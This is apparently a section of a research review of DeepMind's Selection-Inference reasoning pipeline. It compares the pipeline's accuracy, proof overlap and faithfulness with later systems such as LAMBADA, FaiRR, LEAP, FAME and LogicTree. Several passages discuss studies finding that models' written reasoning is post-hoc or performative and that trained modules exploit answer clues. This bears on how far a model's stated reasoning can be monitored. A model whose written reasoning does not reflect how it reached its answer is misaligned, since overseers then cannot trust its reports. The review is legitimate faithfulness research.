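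Creswell and Shanahan emphasise the drop in accuracy when the facts are missing, which was 48.8 points for the pipeline, about four for Proof + Answer and almost nothing for EntailmentWriter. Abstention also complicates this comparison, because the pipeline sometimes returned "Unknown" instead of guessing. The next table shows the pipeline's estimated accuracy if it had guessed in those cases.

| System | Rules and facts | Rules only | Drop |
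| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipeline, as reported | 78.3% | 29.5% | 49 points |
| Pipeline, guessing instead of abstaining | about 89% | about 64% | about 25 points |
| Proof + Answer | 65.4% | 61.2% | about 4 points |

Even with guesses added, the pipeline loses much more accuracy than Proof + Answer, so it makes much better use of the facts. However, its 64% accuracy with rules only is slightly higher than the baseline's 61.2%, so splitting the steps doesn't seem to have stopped the trained modules from exploiting clues to the answer in the rules. The split did let the pipeline abstain when the rules contained no such clues.

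Deleting all the facts is also a crude change, because the modules were never trained on such a context. A gentler test would delete one fact, use a logic program to confirm that the statement is no longer provable, and count how often the pipeline still answers. In the Harry example, deleting "Harry is young" is enough to make the statement unprovable.

### Overlap with the reference proof

Both papers also compare traces with reference proofs, using Jaccard similarity. For two sets *A* and *B*, this is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items in both together:

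J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Creswell and Shanahan calculate it separately for the selected statements, for the inferences, and for whole steps, where the selection and the inference must both match.

The trace about the tiger and the cat, one of the ten that the value function scored highest, makes a good example. The question is whether the cat is nice. The reference proof draws six different conclusions: the tiger eats the cat, the cat needs the bald eagle, the cat eats the cat, the cat needs the dog, the cat is cold, and the cat is nice. The pipeline drew all of these except "the cat eats the cat". The two sets share five inferences out of six, so

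J(inferences) = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

Only four of the pipeline's five steps match the reference. The step concluding that the cat is cold doesn't, because it applies a rule about one animal to facts about two. There are 5 + 6 − 4 = 7 different steps in all, so

J(steps) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57

A valid trace from the same list proves that the cow is green. It contains the three steps of the reference proof and one unnecessary step about the bald eagle, so it scores 3/4 = 0.75 on both measures. Scoring only the inferences ranks the invalid trace above this valid one, whereas scoring whole steps ranks the two more sensibly.

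Scoring whole steps still has limits. In a problem with several proofs, such as Anne's, a valid one-step proof scores zero if the reference uses a different rule. Because the score compares steps as sets, which have no order, a proof written backwards would score 1. Even a perfect score would not show whether the system used the trace to reach its answer.

On ProofWriter, the pipeline had the highest overlap for selections and for whole steps, but Proof + Answer and EntailmentWriter had the highest overlap for inferences. Creswell and Shanahan conclude that the one-pass models predict the right intermediate statements without the right reasoning, which fits the printed EntailmentWriter traces. They also note that ignoring order may overstate the baselines' performance, because these models can write a late conclusion without having derived the earlier ones.

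The scoring also favours the pipeline because it leaves out every problem on which a system answered "Unknown". Without search, this removes about 62% of the pipeline's depth-five problems, the ones on which its reasoning went wrong or stalled. Proof + Answer never abstains, so its average includes its failures. A fairer comparison would score all systems on the same problems, including those with unfinished traces.

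The first paper's comparison doesn't have this problem, because its pipeline had no halter. Creswell and colleagues found that the fine-tuned pipeline's steps overlapped significantly more with the reference than did the steps of the same model trained to write the whole proof at once. The one-pass model produced most of the right steps but often put them in the wrong order, repeated some and added unnecessary ones. The extra steps lower its overlap score, but the pipeline had little room to add any if it ran for exactly as many steps as the problem's depth, as it did in the accuracy tests.

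### Human ratings

bAbI has no reference proofs in this format, so the hand ratings by Creswell and colleagues are the main evidence about those traces. For each problem, the two raters had the context, the question, the correct answer and the trace with its final answer, and they answered three yes-or-no questions:

1. Is the selection in the context?
2. Is the selection logically valid?
3. Does the inference follow from the selection?

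On average, they judged 60% of the pipeline's selections valid, against 47% for chain of thought, and 56% of its inferences correct, against 38%. With 250 problems per method, gaps of this size are unlikely to be chance. The results for the first and third questions vary a lot by task:

| bAbI task | Selection in context, chain of thought | Inference correct, chain of thought | Inference correct, pipeline |
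| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One supporting fact | 82% | 52% | 96% |
| Two supporting facts | 68% | 16% | 24% |
| Three supporting facts | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Deduction | 62% | 68% | 100% |
| Induction | 42% | 52% | 58% |

The pipeline scores 100% on the first question by design, while the chain of thought averages 52%.

Most of the pipeline's lead in correct inferences comes from two easy tasks, single supporting fact and deduction. A printed chain of thought suggests why. Asked where Mary is, the model wrote that Daniel had gone to the garden and that Mary was therefore in the garden. It could make this mistake because its input included the question about Mary. The pipeline's inference module would have received only the sentence about Daniel, so nothing in its input would have led it to mention her. This is some of the better evidence for withholding the question.

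The ratings are less solid. The raters accepted all 50 of the chain of thought's selections on that task, yet one selection in the example is Daniel's trip, which is irrelevant to where Mary is. Either this example wasn't in the sample, or "valid" meant little more than "usable in some inference". Raters who have the correct answer may also judge a trace more leniently when it reaches that answer. Using independent raters who don't know the answer or which system wrote the trace would be an inexpensive improvement.

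### Damaging the reasoning

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether the answer depends on the trace. They mention *Selection-Inference* among methods that may be faithful by construction, but point out that the paper does not "explicitly measure faithfulness".

"Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning" compares three ways of prompting an Anthropic model, using 1,200 questions. The first is ordinary chain of thought. In the second, the model writes subquestions and answers them within a single generation. In the third, factored decomposition, the model answers each subquestion in a separate call, usually without the original question, and a final call combines the answers. Factored decomposition is the closest of the three to the DeepMind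 pipeline, although its final call does receive the question.

To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, researchers had a model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the steps after it, and asked for the answer again. They also cut the reasoning short at each step to see how early the final answer appeared. In a separate test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer in the question and measured how much accuracy fell.

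| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one generation | Subquestions, separate calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate calls did best on all three tests of faithfulness but had the lowest accuracy of the three methods. The faithfulness results are encouraging for the idea behind the pipeline, but they come from a different system and a 2023 model.

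The 33.6% is also hard to interpret. When the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the damaged step, but it may also have noticed the mistake and corrected it, or the mistake may not have affected the answer.

The same difficulty would arise in the DeepMind pipeline. Suppose we replace "Harry is round" with "Harry is cold" after the second step. "Harry is nice" and the rule about nice people are still in the context, so the pipeline can infer "Harry is round" again. The test would then show an unchanged answer, even though the pipeline relied on its trace throughout.

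The suggestion test, which adds a hint to the question, would be easy to run and more useful. In the science version of the pipeline, the hint could reach the selection module, the value function and the halter's first prompt, but not the inference module or the prompt that picks the option. Any loss in accuracy would have to come from choosing different premises or stopping at a different step, so the test would measure how far a biased selector can change the answer.

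### Removing steps

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) applies two edits to the chains of thought for 50 correctly answered questions per model and dataset. One replaces the entire chain with "...", and the other introduces a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the answer stays the same after either edit, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning.

On ProofWriter, both edits would test only the halter. It should return "Unknown" when the latest inference is "..." and change its answer when "Harry is quiet" is replaced with "Harry is not quiet". It would probably pass, since it was almost perfect on reference proofs, but the empty inference would at least test it on an input it had never seen in training.

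Other tests examine individual steps. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in one step of a maths solution and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to find out whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier steps altered too, to find out whether it was sufficient by itself. The score is the average size of the two effects:

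score(step) = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Many steps had almost no effect. On MATH, a set of competition problems, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps from a chain largely preserved accuracy.

Each selection records exactly which earlier inferences it uses, so a reader can check some of the answer's dependence on the trace without an experiment. In the trace about the green cow, no later step selects the statement that the bald eagle sees the cow, so the step that produced it can't have contributed to the final inference through any inference call. The statement could still have affected later selections, because the selection module reads the whole context. Deleting it and rerunning the later steps would show whether it did.

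*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) cuts chains of thought either at a step that looks invented or at a similar control step from the same problem. Cutting at the step that looks invented left the answer correct or improved it more often than cutting at the control step. The paper interprets this as a sign that many such steps come after the model has settled on an answer. The halter limits this padding because the program stops as soon as the halter accepts an inference. Earlier steps can still be useless, as the repeated ones are.

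### Edits that imply a new answer

A changed answer is stronger evidence that the answer depends on the trace if the new answer follows from the edited trace. Otherwise the edit may just have disrupted the model.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) planted a flawed argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning. Its 7,186 problems include 1,107 in logic, some from the PrOntoQA set on which Kazemi and colleagues ran their version of the pipeline. A model counted as faithful only if its reasoning and answer were consistent both with and without the planted argument, and the argument changed one of them. Twelve open reasoning models failed on 49.7% of outputs, mostly because they were inconsistent. The criterion is debatable, because a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer also fails.

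In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by using tasks in which a fixed calculation turns the intermediate result into the answer. In one task, a model fills in a marking rubric for a chemistry answer and then gives the total score. If the researchers change a rubric entry from true to false, only one new total is correct.

The experiments covered 12 models on four datasets. On three of the datasets, in an average of 18 to 23% of cases, the model's answer matched its own intermediate result, but its answer after an edit did not match the edited result. This happened most often with the largest model, which has 235 billion parameters, when it predicted the output of short programs. Its answers matched its own record of the program's execution 74% of the time, but they also matched the edited record only 16% of the time. The program was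 still in the prompt, so the model could apparently work out the output from there and ignore the edit.

When an external tool calculated the answer from the intermediate result, the gap fell below three points in most cases. Some of the original gap came from models that tried to follow the edit but miscalculated. In the program task, however, Somov and colleagues think the tool kept models from taking a shortcut, since the larger models could already follow the record.

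The DeepMind pipeline blocks the same kind of shortcut by withholding text. On ProofWriter, one could go further and replace the halter with a plain text comparison, making the answer a fixed function of the latest inference and the question. That would leave doubt only about how the pipeline arrives at that inference.

The Harry problem can be adapted to test this:

1. Add the rule "If someone is cold then they are not quiet" to the context. It has no effect yet, because nobody is known to be cold.
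2. Run the pipeline for two steps, so that it infers that Harry is nice and then that he is round.
3. Delete "Harry is young", "Harry is nice" and "Harry is round", and add "Harry is cold".
4. Let the pipeline continue.

The rules now support only one conclusion about Harry, that he is not quiet, so the answer to "Harry is not quiet" should change from "False" to "True". If the pipeline pairs "Harry is cold" with the rule about round people and copies that rule's conclusion, the answer will stay "False". An answer of "Unknown" would mean that the pipeline failed to find the new proof. As a control, one could repeat the test without the added rule. Nothing then follows about Harry, and "Unknown" is correct. A program could generate thousands of such problems and check every expected answer.

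### Editing activations instead of text

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, question whether editing the text of a trace measures what the model did in its original run. A model given an altered step may reread the text and follow it, even if it didn't originally rely on that step.

They gave small Qwen3 models chains of two to six lookups about invented names. For each step, they prepared a second version of the problem in which that step had a different result, and worked out the final answer that would follow. They then compared replacing the name in the written step with activation patching, which left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at that name with those from the second version.

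With the 4-billion-parameter model, editing the text produced the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases and patching produced it in 76.9%, compared with 11.3% for patching at a random position. On matched cases, the rate for editing the text was 11.4 points higher than for patching, and the gap was largest on the easiest problems. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate for patching fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six.

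This objection is much weaker for the links between the pipeline's calls. The program passes only text from one call to the next, so no internal state carries over that a text edit could miss. Editing the text is therefore the right test for these links.

Inside a single call, the objection still applies, and patching could help answer the question the missing-facts test leaves open. An experimenter could give the inference module "Round people are quiet. We know that Harry is round. Therefore," and replace the activations at the second "round" with those from a run where that word was "cold". If the module checks the rule's condition, it should become less likely to write "Harry is quiet". If patching doesn't change the output at any layer, the module is probably copying the conclusion. Editing the word would be a simpler first test and needs no access to the model's internals.

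## How other groups re-ran and changed the pipeline

At least four other groups have run the prompted pipeline on newer or larger models. Each used it as a baseline for its own method, so none had much reason to improve the pipeline's prompts. All four left out the trained halter and value function, so their results provide little evidence about the fine-tuned system of August 2022.

### Re-runs on other models

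Kazemi and colleagues re-ran the pipeline using PaLM on ProofWriter, with and without the "Unknown" questions, and on the version of PrOntoQA with made-up creatures. They kept the original worked examples for ProofWriter and wrote similar ones for PrOntoQA. Their own system, LAMBADA, uses backward chaining. A language model matches rules to goals, and a conventional search algorithm determines what to try next.

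The LAMBADA paper charts accuracy by depth and gives the largest gaps in the text. At depth five, LAMBADA's accuracy was 56% higher than the pipeline's in relative terms on ProofWriter with "Unknown" questions, and 113% higher on PrOntoQA. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the pipeline scored at most 64% on ProofWriter and 47% on PrOntoQA. LAMBADA's relative lead over chain of thought was smaller, at 44% on ProofWriter and 37% on PrOntoQA, so the pipeline's accuracy was about 8% lower than chain of thought's on ProofWriter and 36% lower on PrOntoQA.

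The pipeline's score of 47% is worse than guessing on a true-or-false test because an unfinished proof counted as "disproved" and most of the depth-five PrOntoQA statements were provable. The same default had inflated the pipeline's score in *Selection-Inference*.

Kazemi and colleagues criticise the pipeline for repeating inferences, being unable to correct a wrong first selection, and making too many model calls. It made 3.8 times as many calls as LAMBADA at depth one and 11.8 times as many at depth five.

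They also checked chain of thought's proofs for 50 depth-five ProofWriter questions that it had answered correctly. Only 28% of the proofs were correct, and in 48% the model had made up a fact or rule. They checked LAMBADA's proofs too, but not the pipeline's, so the pipeline may compare better on proofs than on answers.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the modules of such a pipeline are "impervious" to clues that link the question to the answer. This is plausible for a model prompted with a few examples, but it doesn't hold for Creswell and Shanahan's trained modules, which could often answer correctly without any facts.

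Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Planning Helps Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, ran the pipeline with GPT-3.5 on 100 PrOntoQA problems at each of three depths. It scored 92% at depth one, compared with 76% for chain of thought, but 53% at depth five, compared with 66% for chain of thought. Creswell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on ProofWriter, where their pipeline beat the baselines at depths zero and one but its lead shrank as depth increased. They attributed this partly to the limits of prompting the selection module.

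Two more papers used ProofWriter with the "Unknown" questions included. *DetermLR* (2023) tested two OpenAI models on 600 depth-five problems and counted correct answers. *LogicTree* tested three later models and reported proof accuracy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of the first two models in this table.

| Model | Measure | Chain of thought | Selection-inference | The paper's own method |
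| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Answers | 45.0% | 50.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4 | Answers | 67.4% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Proofs | 51.8% | 55.3% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | Proofs | 73.5% | 68.0% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Proofs | 75.5% | 61.7% | 95.8% |

The pipeline helped the weaker model in each paper more than the stronger ones, and it made GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 worse, possibly because a strong model can plan a proof in one long generation, while the pipeline makes it choose premises again in every call. Even GPT-4's lead of 3.3 points could be chance with 600 problems. Taking the most common answer from 16 chains of thought came within 1.3 points of the pipeline, which averaged more than 17 steps per problem.

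Re-runs on PrOntoQA gave conflicting results. The pipeline beat chain of thought with every model in *DetermLR* and, on a later variant of the dataset, with every model in *LogicTree*, but it lost at depth five in the other two papers. The re-runs used different models, prompts and scoring rules, and any of these differences could change which of two prompted methods scores higher. None of the re-runs found a large advantage for the pipeline on deep problems.

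### Choosing a rule, then its facts

The selection module has to find a rule and the right facts for it in a single step. *FaiRR* (Sanyal, Singh and Ren, 2022) uses a separate model for each. It came out two months before *Selection-Inference*, so it is a parallel design rather than a response.

On the Harry problem, FaiRR's rule selector would receive the question and the whole context, and should pick "Young people are nice". The fact selector would then receive the question, this rule and the three facts, but none of the other seven rules. It accepts or rejects each fact, so it can pick one fact for this rule and two for "Red, big people are nice" with no cap on the number of facts and no stop option. A third model writes the conclusion from only the chosen rule and facts. The rule selector can also stop instead of picking a rule, and a program then searches the conclusions for the statement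 or its negation.

Sanyal and colleagues compared FaiRR with the iterative ProofWriter system, which derives everything it can. They trained and tested both on problems up to depth three, including statements with no proof. FaiRR was 3.5 times faster at solving a set of problems up to depth five, because it looks only for relevant conclusions. It was slightly less accurate on ordinary problems, with 98.8% of proofs correct against 99.7%, but it coped better when the researchers replaced the names with new ones:

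| Test | Iterative ProofWriter | FaiRR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers, original problems | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Answers, new names | 89.6% | 96.8% |
| Answers, new names, depth three only | 72.7% | 89.8% |
| Answers, new attributes | 97.8% | 96.7% |

One of their examples suggests why the names mattered. From the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When the researchers added "Steve is blue", ProofWriter cited the same rule and the same fact about Chris but concluded that Dave is quiet, although nobody called Dave appears in the context. A model given only the two cited premises would have had the same input both times, so the extra fact couldn't have misled it. This is good evidence that hiding unselected premises can improve the accuracy of the inference as well as its readability.

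FaiRR's main weakness is stopping too soon, which caused 80% of a sample of 50 errors. Wrong inferences caused the rest. Stopping early does no harm when a statement has no proof, which may help explain why FaiRR was right on 99.6% of such statements. Its third model also trains only on selections that support a conclusion, so it could learn the same copying shortcut as DeepMind's inference module.

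### Looking ahead before choosing

Splitting selection in two doesn't help with the early steps of a deep proof, where the right rule may share no words with the question. Zhao and colleagues' system, LEAP, addresses this by trying out each candidate selection before choosing one.

For each candidate, LEAP draws the conclusion, adds it to a temporary copy of the context, and runs a few more steps of selection and inference. A separate model, the verifier, estimates how likely each of the later conclusions is to entail the goal. The candidate's score combines its original probability with the best of these estimates:

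score(*s*) = log *p*(*s*) + α × max log *p*(goal | *y*)

Here *s* is the candidate selection, *y* ranges over the conclusions from the trial steps, and α sets the weight of the look-ahead.

Suppose the goal is "Harry is quiet" and the selection model prefers a first step about Bob, giving it a probability of 50% and the right step about Harry only 20%. Two trial steps after "Harry is nice" lead to "Harry is round" and "Harry is quiet", which the verifier rates at 95%. The trial steps after "Bob is nice" lead to "Bob is quiet", which it rates at 5%. With α = 10, the value in the paper, the scores are

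- Harry: log 0.2 + 10 × log 0.95 ≈ −2.1
- Bob: log 0.5 + 10 × log 0.05 ≈ −30.7

LEAP's look-ahead easily overrides the selection model's choices. LEAP also uses look-ahead to compare alternative conclusions from one selection, and it keeps the best few traces, as in ordinary beam search. The 2022 value function, by contrast, estimates a step's usefulness without looking ahead.

Steering the search toward the goal with look-ahead can also lead the verifier to accept wrong conclusions. On science problems from EntailmentBank, look-ahead raised accuracy on provable goals from 42% to 86%, averaged over all possible cut-offs for accepting a proof. On goals with no proof, it lowered accuracy from 78% to 54%, because the search kept finding conclusions that the verifier incorrectly matched to the goal.

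Zhao and colleagues fixed this by training the verifier on its own mistakes. They ran the search on goals that had no proof, then trained the verifier to score the resulting conclusions lower than those from correct proofs. Accuracy on unprovable goals rose to 82%, with no loss on provable ones. These negative examples are much harder than the random substitutions Creswell and Shanahan used.

On PrOntoQA, both versions of LEAP used GPT-3.5 for selection and inference:

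| Method | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | 76% | 72% | 66% |
| Selection-inference | 92% | 65% | 53% |
| LEAP, original verifier | 92% | 81% | 70% |
| LEAP, retrained verifier | 91% | 81% | 73% |

Look-ahead made no difference at depth one, where there is nothing to plan, but added 20 points at depth five with the retrained verifier. With 100 problems per depth, that gain is too large to be chance, but the seven-point lead over chain of thought could be due to chance.

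Look-ahead improved results but made the system slower, increasing the average time per problem on EntailmentBank from 2.8 to 31 seconds with small models. LEAP also selects exactly two statements per step in these experiments, so it has the same trouble with two-condition rules as Bostrom and colleagues' earlier system.

The inference module still receives only the selection. In the GPT-3.5 version, its prompt also includes an instruction to answer "None" if nothing follows, one of the remedies suggested earlier for invalid selections. Zhao and colleagues note that the module's conclusions were almost always correct when the selection was correct, but they don't report how often it answered "None" when it should have. As in the 2022 beam search, an invalid step that leads to the goal could still score well, because the look-ahead score doesn't measure whether the trial steps are valid.

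### Replacing the beam search

Beam search has a related problem in that it can't return to a partial trace it has dropped. *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced it with Monte-Carlo planning, a method best known from game-playing programs. Their system, FAME, turns each answer option into a statement and then tries to prove each one.

A model called the controller proposes actions, such as combining two premises. The program builds a tree of possible traces by repeating three operations:

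1. It starts at the root and follows the most promising actions until it reaches one it hasn't tried.
2. It carries out that action and scores the new partial trace.
3. It passes the score back to the earlier actions that led there.

An early step therefore gets credit for what it makes possible later. To decide which action *a* is most promising, the program picks the one with the highest value of

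*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the action's value so far, *P*(*a*) is the weight the controller initially gives it, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries from that point, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours actions the program has rarely tried, so the program can retry a step that started poorly.

FAME also separates two kinds of correctness that the 2022 value function combined. One part of its score estimates whether each step is valid, and the other estimates whether the final conclusion supports the answer option. Accuracy on a development set fell from 67.7% to 61.0% without the validity estimate, and from 67.7% to 52.9% without the support estimate.

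On EntailmentBankQA, FAME scored 91.5% on Task 1 and 78.2% on Task 2, compared with published results of 83.2% and 72.9% for the full pipeline by Creswell and Shanahan at DeepMind. FAME's models have about 2 billion parameters in total, while each module of Creswell and Shanahan's pipeline has 7 billion.

It is less clear how much of this gain comes from the planning. Hong and colleagues also ran beam search inside FAME with the same limit of 30 actions, in a harder setting where the system had to retrieve its own facts. Monte Carlo planning scored 67.7% and beam search 64.2%, a difference of six or seven questions out of 187. Raising beam search's limit to 100 actions increased its score only to 65.0%, so its lower score was not simply due to a lack of computation.

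More important for faithfulness, FAME's inference module receives the statement to be proved along with the selected premises. Hong and colleagues included the statement to make the module's conclusions more relevant, but Creswell and Shanahan considered withholding it an essential safeguard.

In one printed example of this effect, the question is how long the moon takes to orbit the earth, and one option is seven days. FAME selected the statements that the orbit takes one month and that a week is seven days, and its inference module concluded that the orbit takes seven days. The validity check gave this step a score of 0.0009, and FAME correctly chose 30 days. So the check can catch a conclusion that the module has copied from the goal, but the design now depends on the check to do this.

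The check misses many errors. In a manual evaluation of 50 questions, three students judged 66% of FAME's steps valid. Only 46% of its answers had true premises, valid steps throughout and a conclusion that supported the chosen option. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT met that standard on only 14% of the questions, though it answered 92% correctly.

### Checking conclusions before keeping them

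LEAP and FAME improve the choice of steps. Other redesigns try to keep bad conclusions out of the context. *DetermLR* infers each new conclusion from selected premises, then checks whether it follows from them, whether it helps with the question, and whether it repeats something already known. It keeps only conclusions that pass all three checks, and records failed attempts so that the model can avoid them.

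This system answered 79.2% of ProofWriter questions correctly with GPT-4, compared with 70.7% for the original pipeline. It scored 68.3% without its memory of earlier steps, so most of the gain seems to depend on that memory. This makes sense because the original pipeline often repeated itself.

*LogicTree* is the best-documented recent system that keeps separate selection and inference calls. It uses prompted models and needs no training. The program starts from one fact, and the first module selects every rule whose conditions that fact at least partly meets. The second module tries to draw a conclusion from the fact and one of these rules. If a condition is missing, a third module searches the context for a suitable fact, and the second module tries again with the rule and both facts.

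On the Harry problem, the fact "Harry is young" matches two rules: young people are nice, and anyone young and red is white. The first gives "Harry is nice". The second also requires "Harry is red", which the program looks for and doesn't find, so it abandons that branch. In the Erin trace, the 2022 pipeline was also missing a condition but wrote the conclusion anyway. The program also abandons a branch if its conclusion is already known, which prevents the loops that used up so many of the original pipeline's steps.

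The inference module still receives only the rule and the facts for the current step. The question affects selection even less than it did in 2022. As the paper describes them, the modules choose premises that fit together, and the question mainly affects the order in which the program tries them, through simple word overlap. It is therefore less of a concern that the selector may have already predicted the answer.

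*LogicTree* reports 97.0% proof accuracy on ProofWriter with GPT-4o, 29 points above the original pipeline with the same model. Across five datasets, GPT-4o in this system beat o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, by 7.6% on average. Since the newer system keeps the same basic separation, these results suggest that the prompted pipeline did badly because of how it searched and selected. However, the system's designers reported these results themselves, and they used models from early 2025.

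### Training with reinforcement learning

None of these systems trained its modules by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of from reference steps. Reinforcement learning would suit the selection module well, because it could reward valid steps that appear only in alternative proofs.

Zhao and colleagues describe the architecture of RLET, an early attempt from 2022, as similar to their own. The evidence for RLET is modest. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, it reproduced the complete reference proof on 6.9% of EntailmentBank problems and FAME did so on 11.9%, though the test is harsh because it requires an exact match.

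More recent work often trains only one part of the pipeline or merges the parts. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) trains models only on selection. The model has to name the smallest set of premises that proves a statement, in one step and without drawing any conclusions. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) trains models with rewards from a formal checker, on ProofWriter among other datasets. Its model, Proof-R1, receives all the premises and the question in one prompt and writes its proof as a series of structured actions. Because the model can see the question when it draws conclusions, the checker has to discourage unsupported steps, as withholding the question did in 2022.

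### Current models without a pipeline

Current models can answer shallow deduction problems without a pipeline. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (October 2026) tested eight models on generated true-or-false problems in the syntax of Prolog, a logic programming language. All scored close to 100% at shallow depths, and most declined sharply only after depth 10. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to depth 16. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Both models already have successors, so these limits are probably out of date. The 2022 pipeline scored 63.4% on ProofWriter's hardest standard problems, which have depth five. The comparison is indirect because ProofWriter uses English sentences and different rules. The models that Canoğlu and Qara tested on ProofWriter in 2026 also still left some answerable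 questions undecided. Length can also cause models to fail on problems written in plain English. In *CogniLoad* (2025), a set of generated puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 97% at the shortest puzzle length to 27% at the longest.

These scores are strong evidence that splitting the steps is unnecessary for accuracy at the depths DeepMind tested. They don't show whether the models' written steps are valid, or whether the answers depend on them. Tests that mark the proof itself come closer to showing this. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 89% on one task under the more lenient of two marking schemes and 84% under the strict one, while Grok 4 dropped from 82% to 68%. A program can check every step of a formal proof, but it can do the same for the 2022 pipeline's English traces only on datasets as regular as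 ProofWriter. Even a flawless proof doesn't show which premises the model used to reach its answer, whereas the pipeline's program records which premises each inference call received.
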